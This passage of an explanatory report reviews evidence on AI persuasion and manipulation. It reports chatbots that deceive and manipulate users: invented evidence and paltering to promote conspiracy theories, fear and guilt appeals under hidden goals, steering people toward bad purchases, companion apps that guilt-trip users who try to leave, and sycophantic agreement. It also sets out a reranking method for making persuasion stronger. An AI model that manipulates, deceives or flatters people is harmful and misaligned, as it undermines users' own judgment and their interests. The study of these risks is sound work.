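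Temporality means that the cause came before the effect. This is hard to establish here because someone in the early stages of psychosis may sleep badly and talk to a chatbot all night, in which case the illness would be causing the long sessions. The same problem affects what Hill called the biological gradient, the tendency for more exposure to go with more harm. Chat logs at least include exact times, which researchers on smoking could not get by asking people about their habits.

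A claim is plausible if it has a believable mechanism, and coherent if it fits what else is known. If chatbots were tripling the risk of delusions among hundreds of millions of people, psychiatric wards ought to be noticeably fuller. Analogy means comparing the suspected cause with similar ones, such as a relative who reinforces someone's delusion by sharing it. Experiment, in Hill's sense, includes observing what happens when someone removes the suspected cause. Researchers could do this if a developer replaced a sycophantic model with a blunter one on a known date and released the figures.

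### Severity, scale, probability and reversibility

The strength of the evidence for a harm doesn't determine how much the harm matters, which depends on its severity, scale, probability and reversibility. Severity is how bad the harm is for each person or institution that suffers it, and scale is how many suffer it. Probability is how likely the harm is to happen, and reversibility is whether it can be undone. If a chatbot moved fifty million voters by half a point on a tax question, the scale would be enormous but the severity very low, and next month's news might reverse the change. A chatbot that contributed to one death would be involved in a harm of the greatest severity, which is irreversible but has a scale of one.

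Severity and scale are easy to confuse. Perset and Aranda define risk as a function of probability and severity, and give the example of a chemical plant that poses a greater risk in a densely populated area. But a crowded neighbourhood increases the number of people an explosion injures, which is scale, without making each person's injuries worse. Perset and Aranda do separate severity, geographic scale and reversibility in their list of the dimensions of harm, along with whether a harm is potential or actual.

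They define an AI disaster as one that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its capacity to cope using its own resources. They add that many smaller incidents could accumulate into a serious one. That possibility matters for persuasion because a single conversation rarely does much damage, but anyone who relies on it still has to show that the small harms add up rather than cancel out or fade. In the tax example, half of the voters might have moved in each direction, in which case the shifts could cancel out.

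Multiplying probability, severity and scale gives an expected harm, which helps in comparing risks, but the single number does not show which factors were measured. A high total may rest on a well-measured scale and a guessed probability. Lawmakers and developers have to decide whether to act on such a guess before better evidence arrives.

### A harm too rare for a trial

An invented example shows how hard it is to detect a rare harm that also has other causes. A chatbot has 10 million users. In a year, 20 in every million people like them would suffer a certain severe psychiatric crisis anyway, which makes 200 cases. Using the chatbot carries a relative risk of 1.5, meaning that the rate among users is one and a half times what it would otherwise be:

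$$10 \times 20 \times 1.5 = 300 \text{ cases}, \qquad 300 - 200 = 100 \text{ extra cases}$$

In a careful year-long trial with 1,000 people using the chatbot and 1,000 not using it, the expected number of crises would be 0.03 among the users and 0.02 in the control group. There is about a 95% chance that nobody in either group would have a crisis. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the trial would need roughly four million people in each group.

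A trial that found no cases of a harm would rule out very little. If none of 1,000 people suffers the harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level, which would be 30,000 people among 10 million users. Researchers could learn more by measuring something more common that tends to precede a crisis, such as lost sleep, if they had good reason to think the two were connected.

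The company could also compare all 10 million users with the rest of the population. Chance would be a minor worry, since a group with 200 expected cases would rarely have many more than 230. But if people at higher risk are drawn to the chatbot, so that 30 in a million of its users would have had a crisis anyway, that would account for all 100 extra cases. The comparison has enough cases to find the effect, which the trial does not, but it depends on knowing how many of these users would have had a crisis without the chatbot.

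Even a perfect measurement of the rate would not show which people the chatbot harmed. Of the 300 people who had a crisis, 200 would have had one anyway, so on the statistics alone each has about a one in three chance of being among the 100 extra cases. A family trying to show that the chatbot was probably responsible would need further evidence, such as the conversations.

### Cambridge Analytica

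Cambridge Analytica was a political consultancy that used data and machine learning to predict voters' personalities and target advertising at them. It closed before today's chatbots existed, but it remains a familiar example of technology supposedly controlling voters. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* reports that the 2018 scandal concerned the alleged misuse of personal data on 87 million people, mostly in the United States. The data had allegedly played a part in the Brexit referendum and the American presidential election of 2016. Decision Marketing's *UK data giants ‘off the hook’ over Cambridge Analytica* reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had opened an inquiry in May 2017 after claims that the firm and its parent group, SCL, had influenced the Brexit vote.

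Investigators went through 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents. Their final account, a letter to Parliament from the ICO (2020), confirms that data was taken on a huge scale. About 300,000 Facebook users had used a personality quiz app by Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University academic. Because the app also collected data about their Facebook friends, Facebook estimated that it had gathered data on up to 87 million people. Kogan's company passed on data, or predictions derived from it, about some 30 million American voters.

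The ICO was much less impressed by what the firm did with the data. The firm's methods were mostly standard and used freely available software. Its models had some success in predicting the traits of people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. SCL's marketing claimed over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the regulator thought might be an exaggeration. One dataset had 3,000 points on each of 100 million people, while the personality inventories had 10 points on each of 30 million. Some of the firm's staff doubted its leaders' public claims. Companies that sell persuasion have an obvious reason to exaggerate their power, and this firm's critics had their own reason to believe its claims.

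The ICO concluded that Kogan's data could not have been used in the Brexit referendum, because the data the firm received was about American voters. It found no involvement by the firm in the campaign beyond early enquiries about data from the UK Independence Party, whose membership data the firm had analysed. The firm probably intended to use Kogan's data for targeted advertising in the United States, but the ICO could not determine whether any particular campaign had used any particular part of it.

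It is very well established that the app collected people's data without their knowledge, but the evidence that the firm changed votes is much weaker. The method of collection is known, and the app took data from an estimated 87 million people. Facebook paid the ICO £500,000, and American regulators approved a fine of $5 billion. The claim about votes rests on a possible mechanism of doubtful accuracy and some evidence that targeted advertising took place. The ICO's letter reports no experiment showing that the firm's personality-based messages worked, no voter whose choice they altered, and no estimate of how many such voters there were. Nobody has shown how many of the 87 million the firm persuaded of anything. Later experiments on personalised messages can show whether such methods work in general, but not whether this firm succeeded in 2016.

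The missing evidence does not prove that nothing happened. The ICO's job was to investigate the use of personal data, not to measure changes in votes. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) complained that the letter was limited in scope and that pro-Brexit figures were presenting it as if it ruled out any wrongdoing. The US Senate intelligence committee also reported that it could not obtain the firm's corporate communications, which the British authorities had seized. When an MP raised this at a UK parliamentary hearing, the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, replied that the committee had never asked her office for those communications.

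A campaign could have tested the claim quite cheaply during the 2016 election, though nobody can run that test now. It could have shown ordinary advertisements instead of personality-based ones to a random tenth of the voters on its list, then surveyed both groups after the election.

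## How far AI changes beliefs and actions in experiments

Researchers have since run that kind of comparison on chatbots many times, though with paid volunteers instead of a campaign's voters. These experiments measure efficacy, which is how much a system changes the beliefs or behaviour of people exposed to it, compared with a control group. At best, they are evidence of an effect in the laboratory.

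*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment, the AI Security Institute study that Simon and Stafford discuss. The researchers had 76,977 UK adults chat with one of 19 language models, which was instructed to argue for one of 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes.

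The March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, compared with 8.6 for the August 2024 version. The researchers believe the two are about the same size, so the difference probably came from how OpenAI trained the model after it had learned to predict text. They estimate that a model built with ten times the computing power of the leading models would move opinions by only another 1.6 points.

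Some participants only read a 200-word message written by a model, which moved them by 6.1 or 6.9 points, depending on the model. Conversation added about three points. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. A three-point advantage is easy to miss without a very large sample, which may explain the disagreement.

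Hackenburg and colleagues also trained models to persuade. They used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's views. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies, and the second model chose the one it rated most persuasive. Freely available models achieved 7.3 points without this method and 2.3 more with it. The leading commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. With this method, a small model matched the August version of GPT-4o, so someone with modest equipment could build a persuasive chatbot that no company supervises.

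The researchers estimate that combining the best model, instructions and training would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.1 points. About 30% of the factual claims in such conversations would be inaccurate.

### Voters and campaign advertisements

People may hold firmer views about a presidential candidate than about a detail of housing policy, so Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments before the American presidential election of 2024 and the Canadian and Polish elections of 2025. Participants were randomly assigned a chatbot that supported one of the candidates. In the American experiment, with 2,306 participants, the chatbots had a stronger effect on people who opposed the chatbot's candidate than on those who already supported that candidate, according to Nature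 Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release from the journal that published the study.

Lin and colleagues also asked how people would vote if the election took place that day. Americans who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 points more likely to choose Harris than those who had talked with the pro-Trump one, and the equivalent difference for Trump was 2.2 points. In Canada the differences were 8.4 points for Mark Carney and 9.8 for Pierre Poilievre, and in Poland 9.5 for Rafał Trzaskowski and 6.3 for Karol Nawrocki. These figures compare two chatbots arguing for opposing candidates, so the effect of either one alone is smaller. For example, people were 2.1 points more likely to choose Harris after talking with the pro-Harris chatbot than before. The researchers had not planned the American vote analysis in advance, which makes it weaker evidence than their main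 results.

The American chatbots also raised the stated chance of voting among their own candidate's supporters by between two and three points. It could not rise much, because the typical supporter had already put it at 100%. In Canada, the researchers found no significant overall effect on this measure.

Chatbots persuaded more people than a campaign-style video did in an experiment reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from four companies in two experiments with 19,145 participants. In the first, some people chatted with a model that argued for letting immigrants without legal status pay the lower, in-state rate of college tuition. Others watched a 30-to-60-second campaign-style video making the same case, and a control group watched something unrelated. The video raised the share of people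 who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3.

On a second issue, the chatbots argued against a higher minimum wage and increased opposition by 13.6 points. The rival advertisement failed to display, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by adjusting the result of an earlier experiment for differences between the two groups of participants. These figures look much larger than those of Hackenburg and colleagues partly because they are based on how many people agree, not how far each person moves along a scale from 0 to 100. Someone who goes from neutral to mild agreement counts fully here but would move only part of the way along that scale.

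Part of the chatbots' lead may come from longer exposure, since the typical conversation had seven exchanges and the chatbot wrote 614 words. However, a campaign can show a video to people who never asked for it, which is much harder to do with a conversation. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, though even Grok was more persuasive than the advertisements.

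### Plain information against psychological techniques

In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned each chatbot one of eight strategies. The simplest, an instruction to be as persuasive as possible, produced a shift of 8.3 points. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points. Some of the more psychological strategies did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values, and deep canvassing, in which a persuader listens without judgment and trades personal experiences.

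The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Strategies that produced more claims tended to persuade better, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. The correlation was strong (0.77) but very uncertain (interval 0.09 to 0.99), because there were only eight strategies to compare. Across all the models, instructions and kinds of training they tried, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

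Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When the researchers told the March version of GPT-4o to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation instead of fewer than ten, and the share of accurate ones dropped from 78% to 62%. The false claims don't seem to explain why the model was persuasive, since a model told to invent evidence in a separate test became less accurate but no more persuasive. The loss of accuracy may be a side effect of making so many claims, because a chatbot that has to produce 25 in a few minutes may run short of true ones.

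Election experiments also mostly suggest that facts make chatbots more persuasive. When Lin and colleagues told the pro-Poilievre chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, the rise in people saying they would vote for him fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. But the same instruction made no significant difference for Carney or for either candidate in Poland. Chen and colleagues used the exact wording of the information strategy and found that it helped some models slightly but reduced the effect of GPT-4.1 from 17.1 points to 12.7. Using facts is therefore a good general strategy for today's chatbots, but instructing them to do so doesn't make every model more persuasive.

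### AI against champion debaters

Older research generally found that AI and people persuaded about equally well. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a review by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments. The review found that AI and people did not differ in their influence on attitudes or behaviour, but AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set newer models against much stronger opponents. Their four experiments comprised 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. In the first three, the persuaders argued for British policies, and a control group chatted about something non-political. The debaters included four world champions. They voted on which policies everyone would argue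 about, and they competed for prizes of up to £1,000. On average, every group of humans lost to the AI:

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | Four days' notice, 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Seven days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
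| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research, plus the coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with about 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which could have been chance. The highest estimate for any individual, a coached debater, was still 4.0 points below the AI's average.

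An elite debater typically took about a minute and a half to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6.

This tie is the best available evidence about why AI wins. The researchers kept the AI's task the same but limited how much it could write and how quickly. If its advantage came from choosing better words or reading people better, some of the lead should have remained, but none did. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants' ratings of its arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell by nearly 12 points, while their ratings of how well it understood them fell by about 7. So the AI seems to win mainly by supplying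 more information, though shorter messages also leave less room for warmth.

The researchers restricted the length and speed of the AI's replies together, so the tie doesn't show how much each contributed. Long, instant replies may also persuade people by giving them less time to think of objections. Even the slower AI was as persuasive as a coached champion, and it needed no rest or prize money. Anyone using AI to persuade people would have no reason to slow it down.

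Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener, or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Some of their data fits the last explanation, since participants' sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

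### Does personal information help?

Many people who fear persuasive AI assume, as they did with Cambridge Analytica, that a message works much better when it is tailored to the individual. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, note that the benefit of tailoring depends on people responding differently to the same message. If the argument that best persuades a retired farmer also works best on a student, a persuader gains nothing by knowing which of them is reading.

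*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, by Matz and colleagues (2024), is often cited as evidence that personalisation works. In one experiment, people read AI-written political messages that either matched their ideology or didn't. They rated the matching messages as more persuasive and were willing to donate more to politicians who used them. For each standard deviation by which a participant was more liberal, a politician using liberal rather than conservative messages gained about $2 out of $100.

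In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalising a conversation. In the simplest, they told the model what the person thought about the issue and why. In the other two, they trained models on this kind of information plus nine other details, such as age, gender and party. On average, personalisation added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than one point. Argyle and colleagues likewise found that targeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

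These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. Matz and colleagues compared messages that suited people with messages that suited somebody else, so part of the difference they found may come from badly matched messages putting people off. Hackenburg and colleagues compared tailored arguments with good general ones, which is closer to the choice a campaign faces. They also measured changes in opinion, whereas people who rate a message as persuasive may not have changed their minds. Their estimate is therefore the better guide to political persuasion, and it suggests that personalisation helps slightly.

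These experiments may understate what personal data could do in other settings. Even a chatbot that starts with no information about someone learns about them as they type, so the "generic" conversations were already partly tailored. Nine personal details are also far fewer than an assistant with access to years of email would have. Nobody in these experiments tested that much information or tried to exploit a personal weakness such as debt or grief.

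### Raising and lowering false beliefs

The political studies mostly cover questions that reasonable people disagree about. Conspiracy theories are a better test of whether AI can make people's beliefs less accurate. Costello and colleagues fact-checked the theories their participants chose and rated 91% of them false. Participants started out unsure, with their belief at around 55 on a scale from 0 to 100.

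In the first experiment, the researchers used a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards they had removed. It raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for a theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The ordinary version, with OpenAI's safeguards in place, had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. One participant's belief that the government uses aircraft trails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 after a conversation full of invented evidence.

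In the third experiment, the researchers instructed the model to use only accurate information. Its effect when promoting a theory fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against one stayed at 11.0. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model set out the true facts and ended up arguing against the theory. But even when it followed its instructions, it retained 64% of its usual effect. It did this by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For instance, it stressed suggestive facts and left out the context, so checking each sentence would turn up few errors.

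The fourth experiment tested newer models that were allowed to lie. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories or argued against them, so belief fell by 14.0 points among people it was supposed to convince. This is encouraging because it shows that a capable model can resist such instructions, but it also means that a user's protection depends on which company built the chatbot.

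Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, another chatbot told participants in the promotion group that they had been misled and rebutted the false claims. Their belief dropped by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started, and the participant who had reached 99 ended at 10. But conditions were close to ideal, because the correction came immediately and from a chatbot that could address the exact claims the person had heard.

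People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were more resistant. Age and political views made no reliable difference. In the first two experiments, participants thought the chatbot promoting a conspiracy gave stronger arguments and more new information than the one debunking it. Across all four experiments, though, participants rated the debunking chatbots higher overall when the models followed their instructions.

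### Donations and social media posts

Most of these results are answers to survey questions, but the final experiment by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured donations. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate some of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The experiment compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years, on the streets and elsewhere. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with a control group, more than three times the canvassers' increase of 6.6 pence.

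Earlier research had found that conversations packed with facts were less effective at getting people to act politically, so the researchers instead told the AI to explain what an individual donation achieves. The canvassers had to type to strangers, which may not be how they usually persuade people. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is also much easier than setting up a monthly payment.

Costello and colleagues found that when people's beliefs changed, what they were willing to say in public did not reliably change to match. They asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say whether they would share it. After the debunking conversations, the proportion willing to share a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points. Conversations promoting the theory raised it by at most 8.8 points with any model, and these increases could have been due to chance.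 Participants may have been more careful about what they would say publicly than about what they would believe privately. The posts were never published, for ethical reasons, so the results only show what participants said they would do.

### How long the effects last

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues contacted participants again after a month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. In September 2026, the team that tested the debaters resurveyed 2,782 participants five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. People in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

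The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but the pattern is plausible. Most of the effect of a single conversation wears off, though a little can last for most of a year. But a campaign that reaches voters the day before an election needs the effect to last only until they vote, and a fraudster needs it to last only until the transfer goes through. Other harms would require a lasting change or repeated conversations, and none of these experiments tested whether repetition makes the effects build up.

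### From a changed opinion to a harm

The experiments paid people to read and reply. Hackenburg and colleagues regard this as perhaps the most important limit on their 2025 results, because nobody knows how many people would choose to have a long, factual argument about politics with a chatbot in their own time. Lin and colleagues' participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, which might have made them more guarded than ordinary users, or more willing to play along.

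All the conversations with AI were typed. Speech might help people more than it helps AI, since people talk much faster than they type and can use their voice, face and reputation. The persuaders were also strangers to their audience. A chatbot that someone has confided in for a year might have much more influence than any of these models did, but a friend who disagrees with the chatbot might also have much more influence.

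Even a large, lasting change of belief would not by itself be an outcome harm. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, the chatbots moved beliefs about equally far in both directions, and most people would say that a participant who gave up a false theory had benefited. A voter whose support for a new railway rises ten points after she hears good evidence may be better informed. If her support rises from 70 to 80, she was probably going to vote for the railway anyway.

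To find an outcome harm, researchers would have to track what happens to people after the conversation. Suppose a chatbot raises a man's belief that a vaccine is part of a government plot from 50 to 65. He may still get vaccinated, because he has forgotten the conversation or because his wife has booked the appointment. If he stays at home and later becomes seriously ill, the chatbot may have contributed to his illness, but only if he would otherwise have had the vaccine and it would have protected him.

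Ratings of belief can also miss a process harm, meaning harm from the way a chatbot tries to persuade someone. If the chatbot invented a study to frighten a participant but his rating stayed at 50, the experiment would record no effect.

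## How often AI uses emotional pressure, and whether it works

Researchers have to examine what the chatbot wrote as well as what people believed afterwards to catch a failed attempt like that one. Akbulut and colleagues did both with Gemini 3 Pro, a model made by their own company, Google DeepMind. They measured how often it used manipulative tactics under given instructions (its propensity) separately from its efficacy.

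The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each experiment dealt with public policy, finance or health. Participants rated their view from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then rated it again. About a third learned about it from a version of Gemini that had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked with a version that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. The control group turned over cards with short written arguments. These were also one-sided, so the experiments compare a biased chatbot with biased written material.

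In the finance experiments, people divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum) between a safe fund and a risky one. In the health experiments, they chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. Afterwards, participants could give up part of a bonus to support a campaign group or try a supplement, or stake a bonus on the investments they had chosen. The groups, funds and supplements were fictitious, and the researchers told participants so at the end.

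### Counting manipulative cues

The researchers looked for eight manipulative cues, based on the definitions by El-Sayed and colleagues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- blaming or disparaging an outside group
- casting doubt on the people and institutions around the user
- casting doubt on the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one cue when the researchers had asked it to use cues, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. The most common cues were fear, disparagement and guilt.

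Even in the version that produced the 8.8% figure, the model had instructions to win people over secretly, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday use. Simulated conversations, in which another language model played the participant, are a closer guide. Cues appeared in 22.3% of replies when Gemini had a hidden goal and in 1.9% when its task was only to help the participant decide. A hidden goal therefore seems to bring out these tactics even when no one asks for them.

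A language model did the counting. Its labels matched those of outside experts 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set full of borderline cases. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is probably too wide for labeling errors to explain, but the exact rates are uncertain.

### Why more cues did not reliably mean more influence

The table shows how many of the people who initially opposed the side favoured by the chatbot or cards switched sides, and how many people committed money. The percentages are calculated from Akbulut and colleagues' published counts.

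| Outcome | One-sided cards | Hidden goal only | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides, public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched sides, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched sides, health | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Committed money, public policy | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Committed money, finance | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Committed money, health | 10% | 10% | 11% |

On policy issues, the version the researchers told to manipulate used manipulative cues more than three times as often as the other version, but their effects were statistically indistinguishable. Both versions argued a case for at least five exchanges, and ordinary arguments may have produced most of the effect, as the research on information density would suggest.

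Some cues may even make AI less persuasive. Participants were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so when it disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources. These are correlations, and the researchers did not adjust for how many they tested. Gemini might also have appealed to guilt mainly when participants were already resisting, in which case the guilt would not explain their resistance.

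Elsewhere, the instruction to manipulate did lead more people to switch supplements and more people to put extra money into a fund they already preferred. But the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they cannot say whether cues explain these results. The study also had no chatbot that argued the same case openly and honestly, so there is no way to tell how much of Gemini's lead over the cards came from manipulation and how much from conversation.

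In one of the health results, however, the chatbot was less persuasive than the cards. Among people who already leaned towards the supplement being promoted, or had no preference, 58% became much more favourable after reading the cards, compared with 50% after talking with the version of Gemini that had only a hidden goal (odds ratio 0.73, interval 0.58 to 0.93). The cards may have been unusually persuasive because they presented their claims as reviews by other users. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable about health than about the other subjects, perhaps because of its built-in safeguards on medical topics.

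Results also varied by country. Participants in India differed significantly from the British or Americans in 22 of 24 comparisons. They were more willing to commit money on policy and health, even though their existing beliefs strengthened less. A safety test in one country may therefore be a poor guide to another.

None of these outcomes is clearly harmful, and people Gemini talked out of the risky fund may even have made a better choice.

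### Steering people towards bad choices

Sabour and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by including harmful options among the choices. Their 233 participants each played a person with a problem, such as choosing a fitness tracker on a budget or dealing with criticism at work. Each problem had one good solution and three bad ones. The bad purchases included a suspiciously cheap product with hardly any reviews and a tracker that looked cheap but needed a costly subscription. The bad ways of coping were withdrawal, venting and self-blame.

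Participants rated the options, talked with one of three versions of GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated the options again. The neutral version was meant to help. The manipulative version had a hidden target. It earned 100 points for steering the user to one particular bad option, 50 for another bad option and none for the good one. The third version had the same target plus a list of established psychological tactics. All three were given the participant's personality traits.

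In the purchasing problems, people moved to a bad option in 61.4% of cases with the manipulative version and 28.3% with the neutral one. (The paper's abstract gives 62.3% and 35.8%, with no explanation for the difference.) In the emotional problems, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Both effects were 0.68 on Cohen's *h*, a standard measure of the gap between two percentages, where 0.5 conventionally counts as medium and 0.8 as large. Manipulation also made people less likely to switch to the best purchase, which they did in 5.3% of cases with the manipulative version and 31.7% with the neutral one.

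Giving the AI a list of psychological tactics made almost no difference. With the list, 59.6% of users moved to a bad purchase and 41.5% to a bad way of coping. This fits the Gemini results, in which a hidden goal was often enough. The version with the list also used charm more than pressure. For emotional problems, it tried to make the user feel good in 45.8% of its replies and used guilt in only 5.1%.

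Most participants didn't seem to mind the manipulation. In the purchasing problems, 86.8% of those who had talked with the manipulative version described it as helpful. Only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, although the researchers had not asked about motives. Among those who had talked with the version that had the list of tactics, 28.9% mentioned such signs, so the tactics may have made the manipulation easier to spot.

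These effects are large, but the study had only about 40 people for each combination of chatbot and type of problem. Nobody spent their own money or had to live with the result. People may give up an imaginary budget more easily than a real one, and they may defer to a chatbot more readily about a stranger's quarrel than about their own. For ethical reasons, the researchers screened out people with health conditions that might make them vulnerable, so the study doesn't show how such people would respond.

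### Companion chatbots that won't say goodbye

In both of those studies, the researchers gave the chatbot its hidden goal. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, looked for pressure in products that people already use. They held 200 short conversations with each of six popular companion apps, using GPT-4o to write the user's side. They ended each conversation with a goodbye from a prepared list and recorded the app's reply.

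Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, and the rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the chatbot would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described physically holding the user back. The sixth app, Flourish, which its maker presents as a wellness companion, used none of these tactics.

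The audit is good evidence that these replies occur, but not that anyone planned them. Several of the apps offer user-created characters, and a clingy reply may come from a character someone wrote to be clingy. The researchers leave open whether the behaviour comes from the companies' instructions, training or something else. Many people also close the app without saying goodbye. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of real conversations with three chatbots included a farewell, though the share was higher in long conversations.

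To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with an AI companion called Jessie, say goodbye, and receive either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies. Participants could then leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. They stayed for an average of 16 seconds after the polite farewell, and longer after every manipulative reply. They stayed for 42 seconds when Jessie claimed to exist only for them and begged them not to leave, and for 98 seconds when it said it had one more thing to say. The paper's headline figure of up to 14 times more engagement refers to the number of messages people sent, which rose from an average of 0.23 to 3.60.

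People who got the "one more thing" message stayed out of curiosity, while anger led others to write more messages, though not to stay longer. Guilt did not explain any of the effects, and the researchers point out that people have little reason to feel guilty after a 15-minute conversation. Nor did people stay because they were enjoying themselves. Among a sample of those who replied, about three-quarters said again that they were leaving, and many were just being polite. In a second experiment, the curiosity message worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

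The polite reply also ended the conversation, while "one more thing" left it unfinished. A harmless question about the weather might have kept some people talking too, but the experiment didn't include one for comparison.

In a further experiment, people read one of these exchanges and said how they would react. The clingy and coercive replies made them more likely to say they would stop using the app, but the curiosity message did not. The curiosity message kept people longest and was also one of the tactics least likely to drive them away, so commercial tuning would probably favour it.

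On average, the strongest message kept people in the conversation for an extra 82 seconds. If it worked every night for a year, that would add up to about eight hours, although most users would presumably learn to ignore it. Some people might enjoy the extra conversation, while others might find it a nuisance. The experiments did not measure whether anyone lost sleep or whether repeated pressure makes people dependent on a companion, so they show no outcome harm. The replies are still process harms by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition.

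### Flattery and quarrels

Sycophancy is pleasant, so it gives users less to resist than emotional pressure does. The best evidence on how it affects the way people treat each other comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be at fault. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

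They then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault and read either a flattering or a more critical reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked with the sycophantic one felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by about half a point (interval 0.22 to 0.75). The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for feeling in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 for willingness to make amends.

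These results did not differ significantly when the reply sounded warm rather than machine-like, or when participants thought an AI rather than a person had written it. A label saying "written by AI" would therefore probably not help much. In a preprint of the same study, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also report that the sycophantic chatbot was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, which is a plausible explanation for the missing apologies.

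The experiments compare two chatbots, so they do not show whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them more willing to give way. In the real conflicts, nobody heard the other side, and some participants who felt more in the right may have been right. The researchers measured whether participants were willing to apologise, not whether they did.

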